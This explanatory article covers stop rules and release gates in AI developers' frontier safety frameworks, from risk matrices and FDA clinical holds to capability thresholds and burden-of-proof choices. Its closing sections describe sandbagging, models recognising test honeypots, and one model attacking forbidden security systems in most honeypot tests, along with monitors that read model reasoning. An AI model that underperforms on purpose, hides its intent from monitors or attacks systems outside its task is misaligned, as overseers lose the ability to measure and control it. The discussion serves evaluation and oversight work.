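# Stop rules and release gates in AI company risk frameworks

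## What a stop rule is and where it came from

A stop rule is a written rule that requires an activity to halt when a stated condition holds and allows it to restart only when another condition holds. Drug regulators have used such rules for decades. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have written versions of them into their frontier frameworks, the policies they publish for severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. A company that adopts a stop rule commits itself, before money and reputation depend on the answer, to what finding would make it stop work on a model and what it would have to show before resuming.

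A complete stop rule has six parts. The trigger is the finding or event that activates the rule, such as a test result, an accident or a risk score above a set threshold. The scope is the list of activities that must halt, which can range from one training run to all use of a model. The decision-maker is the person or body who declares that the trigger has occurred and orders the halt. Risk treatment is the set of measures the organisation takes during the halt to avoid the risk or reduce its likelihood or severity. The restart condition is the level to which the residual risk (the risk that remains after treatment) must fall, and the evidence the organisation must produce to show this. Exceptions are the cases in which the activity may continue despite the trigger.

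Leaving out a part changes the effect of the rule. A rule with no restart condition becomes either a ban or a pause that ends whenever someone loses patience. If the rule doesn't name a decision-maker, everyone in a company may agree that the trigger has occurred and still wait for someone else to act.

### Where in a model's life a stop can fall

The activity that a stop rule halts depends on the model's stage of development. Development begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents and code. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards good results, and the model's behaviour shifts towards whatever earned the reward. In many RL runs the model uses tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code, so it already acts on computer systems during training.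 The developer's own staff and systems often start using the model well before the public hears of it, a stage called internal deployment. On release, outsiders gain access, either through an interface that the developer controls (an API) or by downloading the model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) lists slightly finer stages. It separates small-scale from large-scale deployment and counts extending the model, such as by adding tools or internet access, as another stage. It lists open-sourcing separately because nobody can reverse it. The UK government also warned that a developer can cause harm without releasing anything, if someone steals or leaks a dangerous model or if the model does damage during internal deployment.

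A release gate is a decision point that a model must pass before it moves to wider use. Holding a model at the gate delays that wider use but doesn't halt anything already running. A pause interrupts work in progress, such as an RL run or the staff's daily use of a model, and so leaves people and expensive chips idle. A company that promises only a release gate has made no commitment about either of those activities.

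A withdrawal removes access to a model that outsiders already use. Because customers may have built products on it, the UK government suggested that developers draw up contingency plans and warn customers beforehand that their access could be reduced. Developers cannot withdraw a model with downloadable weights, because they can delete their own copy but not anyone else's.

A kill switch is a technical means of immediately halting a running model or workload. It can be used to carry out a pause or a withdrawal, but it is not a stop rule, because it has no trigger or restart condition. A company may have a good kill switch but no policy on when to use it. Even a strict policy is worth little if engineers cannot find and shut down every running copy.

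### The risk matrix, worked through

Many organisations set their triggers with a risk matrix, a table that combines a rating for how bad an event would be with a rating for how likely it is. Take an invented case. A hospital uses an AI tool to sort arriving emergency patients by urgency. Its risk policy rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Scores from 20 to 25 make up the critical band, in which use of the tool must stop. Scores from 10 to 19 make up the high band, in which use may go on under conditions. The critical cells are in bold:

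| | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | **20** | **25** |
| Severity 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | **20** |
| Severity 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Severity 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Severity 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

After some near misses, the hospital's safety team finds that the tool ranks certain patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as non-urgent. Such a patient could die in the waiting room, so the team rates severity at 5. It expects more cases within months, so it rates likelihood at 4. The score is 5 × 4 = 20, which is in the critical band, so the hospital switches the tool off and nurses go back to sorting patients by hand.

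To treat the risk, the supplier retrains the tool on sepsis cases, and the hospital has a nurse check every patient the tool ranks as non-urgent. A missed case could still kill, so severity stays at 5, but the team now puts likelihood at 2, which lowers the score to 10. That is in the high band, and the tool returns to use under three conditions: the nurse's checks continue, someone audits the rankings each month, and any new missed case leads to a fresh rating. Some risk remains, but the hospital decided when it set its bands that it would accept a score of 10.

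The weak point is multiplying the ratings, which are only ordinal. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not twice as high. Suppose the hospital had labelled its top severity level 10 instead of 5, because death is far worse than any lesser harm. The levels would be in the same order, but the treated tool would score 10 × 2 = 20 and have to stay off. Redrawing the bands would not fully fix this, since the ranking of hazards would change too. The treated tool would move from below a hazard with severity 4 and likelihood 4 (10 against 16) to above it (20 against 16).

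Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed such tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. Very different risks can receive the same rating, and a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one. When more severe events are rarer, a matrix can lead to decisions worse than random ones. The inputs are also a problem, because two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways. Cox advised using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements in them, but did not call for abandoning them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which builds on his work, argues for fully quantitative assessment with probability distributions.

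These faults matter more in a stop rule than in the ordinary use of a matrix. When a manager uses the matrix to order a list of repairs, an error moves an item up or down the list, but in a stop rule the same error can determine whether the tool runs. At severity 5, a rater who lowers likelihood from 4 to 3 reduces the product from 20 to 15 and lifts the stop, and the raters may well work for the department that wants the tool back. An event of severity 5 also reaches the critical band only at likelihood 4 or higher, so a catastrophe that the raters consider unlikely will never trigger the stop, however large it is. This is a serious gap for frontier frameworks, which mainly address rare and very severe events.

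A hospital can partly fix this by replacing the likelihood ratings with countable frequencies, such as missed cases per 10,000 patients, or by stopping at a lower likelihood whenever deaths are possible. AI developers have mostly taken a different approach. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, the most common trigger in their frameworks is a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability, rather than an estimate of risk.

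### Treatment as an option and stopping as a duty

The hospital's cycle of rating, treatment and re-rating is standard risk management. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018), describes the same cycle. The organisation selects a treatment, carries it out, assesses whether it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it treats the risk again. The standard lists seven treatment options, one of which is to avoid the risk by not starting or not continuing the activity. ISO gives this option no special rank among the seven, which also include buying insurance, keeping the risk by informed decision, and taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity.

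Where no treatment lowers the risk enough, ISO asks the organisation to record the risk and keep it under review. That clause does not require the organisation to stop. *The Orange Book*, the UK government's risk guidance for public bodies, lists nearly the same options and qualifies avoidance with the words "if feasible". A stop rule makes avoidance compulsory above a certain threshold.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closer to such a duty in its AI Risk Management Framework. In the chapter on setting priorities, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that when an AI system's negative risk is unacceptable, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST gives three examples of when this applies: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.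 None depends on a product of scores, and the last allows a stop before anyone is harmed.

The clause only partly covers the six parts. It has a trigger, a scope that includes both development and deployment, and a loose restart condition. But it names no decision-maker, and NIST expressly declines to prescribe a risk tolerance, so each organisation decides for itself which risks are unacceptable and when they are sufficiently managed. The phrase "in a safe manner" matters because a stop can itself cause harm. A hospital that switches off its triage tool at midnight, for example, needs nurses on duty who can sort the patients. NIST also cautions that when an organisation cannot measure a risk properly, it should not infer that the risk is either low or high. This creates a problem for any rule triggered by a measurement. In August 2026, NIST's website carried a notice that the framework was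 being revised.

### The clinical hold

Drug trials have an older stop rule, with a restart condition that has some force. A company or institution that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration. Under its *IND Application Procedures*, the FDA can then impose a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one in progress. In the earliest phase of testing, the grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and a misleading brochure for the doctors involved. The FDA can also impose a hold if the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks, and nobody has to prove first that the drug is dangerous.

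When the FDA places a hold on a proposed trial, nobody receives the drug. If the trial is already under way, the sponsor may not recruit new subjects, and current patients come off the drug unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety. The exception exists because stopping treatment suddenly can harm the patients the hold is meant to protect.

The director of the agency's review division typically issues the order, and internal FDA procedure forbids the director to delegate that authority. The director can give the order by telephone, with a written explanation to follow within 30 days. Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the agency first tries to settle the matter by discussion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) and the provision just before it, the agency's comments to a sponsor about a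 trial are only advisory unless a hold order comes with them.

To restart a trial, the sponsor must answer every deficiency in the hold letter. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to review the answer, but the hold stays in place until the agency notifies the sponsor that the trial may resume. A sponsor who disagrees can ask for reconsideration through an ombudsman and a dispute procedure. If all trials under an application stay on hold for a year or longer, the agency may move the application to inactive status. Termination is a separate act that ends a programme for good. Under the eCFR's *Termination*, the sponsor must end all trials under the application and recall or otherwise dispose of unused supplies of the drug.

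An AI developer could put most of this in its own policy. It could specify that missing evidence triggers a stop, or that work resumes only after each listed defect has been answered in writing. But it cannot by itself copy the separation between the sponsor, who wants the trial to continue, and the agency, which has the legal power to keep it stopped.

### The path into frontier AI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first company policies of this kind to September 2023. According to the 2024 edition, three developers had detailed policies by the following summer: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. The idea was that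 safeguards against a model's misuse, theft or harmful behaviour should keep pace as models became more capable, and that a developer should hold back when they did not.

Governments took up the idea within weeks. Before hosting the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Alongside these policies, the government issued *Emerging Processes*, which lists "responsible capability scaling" as the first of nine kinds of practice and describes something close to a full stop rule. A developer assesses a model's risks before and during development, sets thresholds in advance and commits to particular mitigations at each one. Once the mitigations are in place, it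 assesses the residual risk again, since they may be too weak. If a model reaches a threshold and the mitigations are missing, the developer should be ready to pause training or reduce access.

The paper sets a stricter standard for triggers than a risk matrix does. Thresholds should rest on specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Cox found that ratings of severity and frequency lacked this property. The UK government acknowledged that testing was too immature to catch every risk this way, and that developers would also need expert forecasts and unexpected findings. It also proposed buffer thresholds, set below the dangerous level, so that a model that improves faster than expected does not pass that level before anyone has acted.

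The obligations were much weaker than the design. The practice is to make "preparations to pause", which a company could satisfy by writing a plan it never uses. The UK government called the document a potential menu and said it was not government policy that anyone had to enact.

A firmer promise came at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu.ai, agreed to the text published in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the copy in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it arrived at them, and describes how it will keep risks within them.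 It develops or deploys a model further only if it assesses that the residual risks would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That last promise goes further than a release gate because it also covers development. It goes further than the clause in ISO 31000 because the company must stop the activity if it can't reduce the risk enough, instead of just recording the risk in a register. Its weakness is that the company both sets the threshold, with input from governments and other trusted actors, and assesses whether the residual risk is below it. The commitments are voluntary. They list no exceptions, but the signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. AGORA's copy includes one safeguard against thresholds that are too vague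 to test, a note that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

Four more companies joined later, and METR counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025. The Seoul text set no common threshold for these policies, so each company had to write its own.

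## What triggers a stop

Most companies set capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. A model that can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen crosses such a threshold even while it is only on the developer's own computers, where terrorists can't use it. A risk threshold instead limits how likely and how severe harm may be. The same model might stay within a risk threshold if the developer could show that few people would misuse it or that public health measures would contain an outbreak.

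### Capability or estimated risk

Many regulators in older industries set risk thresholds, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI developer could similarly promise that its model will not raise the probability of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a stated number of percentage points.

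With a limit on expected harm, a developer doesn't waste effort guarding against an ability that turns out to be harmless. Such a limit also puts different hazards into the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, so a company can tell whether it has been equally strict about biology and hacking. Separate capability thresholds for each don't allow that comparison. And a company that fixes its limit before estimating the risk cannot decide afterwards that any estimate is acceptable.

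The risk is hard to estimate. AI developers lack the accident data and well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators have, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. A company also benefits from a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it can usually find a defensible way to reach one. One remedy in the Koessler paper is to break a biological attack into five steps, from the idea to the release of the agent, and have separate assessors estimate the increase in risk at each.

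Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to choose the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year across industries and countries, a 100,000-fold difference.

Capability thresholds avoid most of this difficulty, because a developer can test a model's abilities more reliably than it can forecast how people will use them. But these thresholds don't account for how likely harm is. They can be too strict when nobody dangerous has access to the model. They can also be too lax, since a modest ability available to millions of users may do more damage than a greater one to which access is tightly restricted.

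A cruder option is a compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Forum, like Koessler and colleagues, would use compute only to select models for closer study, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less compute.

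Koessler and colleagues recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model could contribute to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the developer uses for day-to-day decisions. Until risk estimates improve, they want the estimates to inform these decisions but not determine them. When they wrote, companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. A capability threshold set that way still implies a tolerated level of risk, even though no one has stated it.

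Developers still have to assess risk after a model crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that apply in sequence. The first, an enabling capability threshold, identifies a model that could contribute to extreme harm if released without further safeguards. The second, an acceptable deployment or training threshold, determines whether the developer can go ahead with the safeguards in place. To apply the second, the developer has to estimate the residual risk, usually in words instead of numbers, by judging how well its safeguards work and how well society could cope if they failed.

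### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model has Critical capability if it creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

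In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Critical level remained in use that November, when the company gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* has the details). The April 2025 version defines the levels in three areas:

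| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
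| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

Whether a model meets the Critical cyber definition depends heavily on the qualifying words. One way to meet it is to develop working zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The model must develop them without human intervention, at all levels of severity, and for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Succeeding on a practice network or breaking into a single system would therefore not be enough. The other way is to devise a novel strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level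 goal.

"Many" is not defined by a number, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same ten exploits. The autonomy condition is a bigger problem. A model that needed an expert's help once in every attack would not meet it, yet a criminal gang or a hostile state could supply the expert. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, makes a similar complaint about the High cyber level, arguing that AI may massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. The commentary also calls the Critical level extremely high and says the High biology level is unclear about whether a model must help 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

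The comparison date matters too. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so help that a rival's model already gives still counts against a new model. Comparing a model with whatever is available today can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If five companies in turn each release a model that is more dangerous than the last by just under the permitted margin, no model crosses its threshold, but the total risk rises by almost five margins.

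Some hazards have no trigger. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only where it thinks it can measure the ability and understands well enough how it would lead to harm. In 2025 it classed the abilities to undermine safeguards and to replicate and survive without human help as subjects for research, outside the three areas that have these levels.

### Measuring a capability

Testing directly for the harm a developer fears would mean asking a beginner to make a pathogen, so developers use proxy tests, which are safer tasks that require some of the same knowledge and skill. OpenAI runs automated proxy tests on every model its framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. The framework doesn't give these scores. Slower studies with outside experts then check whether the automated tests measure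 the right thing.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows how hard the results can be to combine, because the agent was below, near or above expert level depending on the test. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, browses websites and runs code on a user's behalf. One test asked models to fix serious errors that had been added to 108 published laboratory protocols. The agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, which was 42 per cent. On questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, every model scored above 63 per cent, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none reached the 80 per cent that experts achieved by consensus. On 350 virology problems, all the models beat the average human score of 40 per cent, including GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI did not consider dangerous in this way.

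Expert judgement provides some of the missing evidence. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse harmful requests. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months, and concluded that a beginner would still need practical skills and sound judgement. No beginners took part, so the conclusions about what they could do are informed opinion.

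All these results depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse, using the strongest settings and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry). In its hacking exercises, it counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, which makes sense when an attacker can also try 12 times. For a model with downloadable weights, elicitation should include further training, because anyone with the weights can train it further.

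Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. ChatGPT agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, was assessing it. The agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and it scored below its predecessor on two sets of questions. OpenAI therefore calls its results a lower bound on what a model can do. Contamination causes the opposite error, a score that is too high because the model saw the answers in training or found them online.

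Tests also have to come early enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires automated tests before deployment, and tests on unfinished versions if the company's forecasts suggest that a model could cause severe harm during development. The framework therefore relies on forecasts to catch a model that becomes dangerous halfway through training. By November 2026 the company had added checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment.

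OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that new reasoning methods can improve a model without a major training run, so a company that tests only after such runs will miss some of the gains. Frequent testing has to take little time and money, which is one reason to automate it.

An early-warning margin allows for improvement between tests. If a model can gain up to 10 points on some scale between tests, a developer that wants to act before the model reaches 80 must start at 70. The buffer thresholds that the UK government proposed in 2023 work this way. OpenAI's version is looser. It begins work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it calls for extra controls on models it expects to become Critical. OpenAI doesn't give a number for the margin, so an outsider can't check whether it began in time.

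### Danger shown and danger not ruled out

When the evidence is mixed, as it was for ChatGPT agent, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A rule-in trigger stops work or requires safeguards only if the developer has shown that the model is over the threshold, while a rule-out trigger does so unless the developer has shown that it is not. Two companies that use the same definition and the same tests can therefore reach opposite decisions if they use different triggers.

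In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several minor improvements could together carry a model across it. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

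Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier. At the time, its policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards matched to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model could help with weapons enough to require ASL-3, so it deployed the model under ASL-3 safeguards.

In both cases, the cautious reading required stronger safeguards but did not stop the product from going on sale. A rule-out trigger at the Critical level restricts a developer more, since it can interrupt training and internal use. OpenAI met this trigger with Astra, a model then in development, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability.

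Anthropic's 2026 biological and chemical thresholds show the other burden of proof. CB-1 covers known weapons and CB-2 novel ones. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1, because it could give specific, actionable information useful even to experts. Anthropic found that its successor, Mythos 5, met CB-1 but not CB-2, according to gentic.news. That September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2 either.

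Anthropic had also changed the wording of CB-2 between those assessments and the earlier ones. The threshold had referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under version 3.3 of the policy, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could be able to help a team years before it could replace the team's best scientist. The newer wording is more specific and so easier to apply, but on its face it is also harder to meet.

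The article on gentic.news argues that thresholds of this kind favour the answer "not crossed", because good evidence that a model can replace a world-leading specialist is hard to get. When a company requires that evidence, every gap in the testing makes "not crossed" more likely. The article proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 that would be easier to detect. Anthropic acted more cautiously than its verdict implied, however, and introduced protective measures for both thresholds. It also sells the model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with a different level of protection.

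### A worked decision

How much doubt should be enough to stop depends on how much each mistake would cost. Suppose a developer could delay a model's release to add safeguards, at a cost of $0.6 billion, and the delay would remove any danger completely. Releasing the model now has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm if it is over the threshold, and causes no harm if it is under.

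Releasing a model that is over the threshold does an average of 0.10 × $100 billion = $10 billion of harm. Let *q* be the probability that the model is over. Release then costs *q* × $10 billion on average, and a delay costs $0.6 billion whatever the truth is. Stopping is cheaper when

*q* > 0.6 / 10 = 6 per cent.

So the developer should stop even when it thinks the model is very probably safe. Before testing, it puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 20 per cent, well above the 6 per cent threshold, so it needs evidence of safety before it can release the model.

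The developer has a test with a sensitivity of 80 per cent (the share of over-threshold models it catches) and a specificity of 90 per cent (the share of under-threshold models it clears). Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be over the threshold. The test would miss 40 of those and correctly clear 720 of the other 800. Of the 760 models with a negative result, 40 would therefore be over the threshold, or 5.3 per cent. This is just below 6 per cent, so the developer releases the model.

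Now suppose weak elicitation has reduced the sensitivity to 60 per cent. The test misses 80 dangerous models and still clears 720 safe ones, so a model that tests negative has an 80 in 800, or 10 per cent, probability of being dangerous. The developer should stop, although the model and the test result are the same as before.

| Sensitivity | Chance of being over after a negative result | Average harm from release | Cheaper choice |
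|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.4% | $0.14 billion | Release |
| 80% | 5.3% | $0.53 billion | Release |
| 60% | 10% | $1.0 billion | Delay |

The decision changes at a sensitivity of about 77 per cent. A developer is unlikely to know its test's sensitivity to within a few points, because measuring it would require a supply of models known to be over the threshold. A small change in the starting probability can also change the decision. If it were 23 per cent instead of 20, the developer should stop even with the better test.

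Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. If two independent tests with 60 per cent sensitivity both came back negative, the probability that the model is dangerous would fall to 4.7 per cent, low enough to permit release. If both tests miss dangerous models for the same reason, such as poor scaffolding, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 10 per cent.

A rule-in trigger does badly with these numbers. Of the 240 models that test positive on the better test, 160 (67 per cent) are dangerous. A company that stops only when it is 95 per cent certain a model is dangerous would release the model anyway, accepting $6.7 billion of expected harm to save $0.6 billion. The example shows that for very large harms the burden of proof can matter more than the test. It doesn't show that every trigger should be a rule-out trigger, because release would be the better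 choice if the harm were small or the delay ruinous.

The sum also includes everyone's losses. A developer that expected to pay for only 5 per cent of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, would count only $5 billion of a $100 billion loss. Its expected loss from releasing a model it knew to be over the threshold would be $0.5 billion, less than the cost of the delay, so it would never have a financial reason to stop, however good its tests were.

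### When a test can no longer rule a threshold out

A test becomes saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Proxy tests are easier than the real task, so a low score is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, but a high score may only mean that the test was too easy. As models improve, they stop getting low scores, and developers lose their simplest way of showing that a model is under the threshold. The virology problems of 2025 were largely saturated, since even GPT-4o beat the human average. By 2026, according to the summary in *Section 2*, Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests.

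One response is to build a harder test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Suspecting contamination, OpenAI assembled 20 more serious flaws that had only recently become public in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. While exploiting them, Astra discovered and used two further flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. OpenAI had been unable to rule out Critical ability, but on this evidence it found that Astra had it. New tests settled the matter partly because a working exploit proves the ability without harming anyone, whereas biology has no equally safe demonstration.

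Another response is to compare the new model with one already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on the finding that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risks Anthropic had already assessed. This saves work and is reasonable when the new model really is weaker. But any mistake in the original assessment carries over to every later one, and the method can't be used for the next model to lead the field, which is the one that matters most.

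Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, which the company publishes in regular reports. Koessler and colleagues had expected risk estimates to take on a larger role once they became more reliable. Anthropic made the change as it was running out of capability tests, and the assessment of Mythos Preview relied on judgement calls. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a February 2026 review of that model's system card, had already described the older process as "breaking down", though it agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3.

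Harder tests do not help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. The most direct danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In the worked decision, sandbagging lowers the test's sensitivity, and a fall from 80 to 60 per cent was enough to reverse the result. OpenAI's 2025 framework proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. Such a bound amounts to a rule-out trigger, since the developer assumes the model has ability that the tests did not show.

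Tests of whether a model will break rules are also less reliable if the model can recognise them. In 2026 OpenAI set up "honeypots", which paired very hard hacking tasks with tempting security systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack the forbidden systems in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Either better training or an ability to recognise honeypots could explain Astra's result, and OpenAI's post gives no figure for how often Astra recognised the tests. Even if a model makes no attempt in 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which is a lot for a system that performs millions of tasks.

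One partial check is to read the model's written reasoning, which may show that the model suspects a test or intends to cheat. A model that leaves its intention out of its reasoning is harder to catch, so OpenAI now measures how reliably its monitors can detect such suspicions and intentions, during training and again before deployment.

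## What has to stop: the wording of company frameworks

When a trigger fires, a company can halt the model's release, its use by the company's own staff and systems, or its further training. METR surveyed twelve published policies in December 2025 and counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had both. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver had them only for deployment. Magic, which builds coding models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

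METR counted clauses, but clauses can differ greatly in how strongly they bind a company. A company accepts a duty when it says it "will not" release a model, but not when it says it "may" hold the model back, since it could already do that.

Three of the companies have also published new documents since the count. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April, and the company's web page on the framework's history, *Frontier safety*, lists no later version. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its 2025 framework, a change Meta announced on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026.

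In the table, "binding" means the company says what it will or must do, and "permissive" means it says what it may do. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and xAI follow METR's survey.

| Document | Trigger | Release | Internal deployment | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Binding: safeguards first | Binding at High for cyber only, and only for large-scale use | Binding at Critical: "halt" until a standard exists, with safeguards during development |
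| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Residual risk above acceptable levels | Binding: "not deployed" | Permissive: "may be approved" | Permissive: "may be approved" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | A critical or tracked capability level | Binding: "only after" approval | Binding for high-risk uses, at the AI research and misalignment levels | Depends on security alone |
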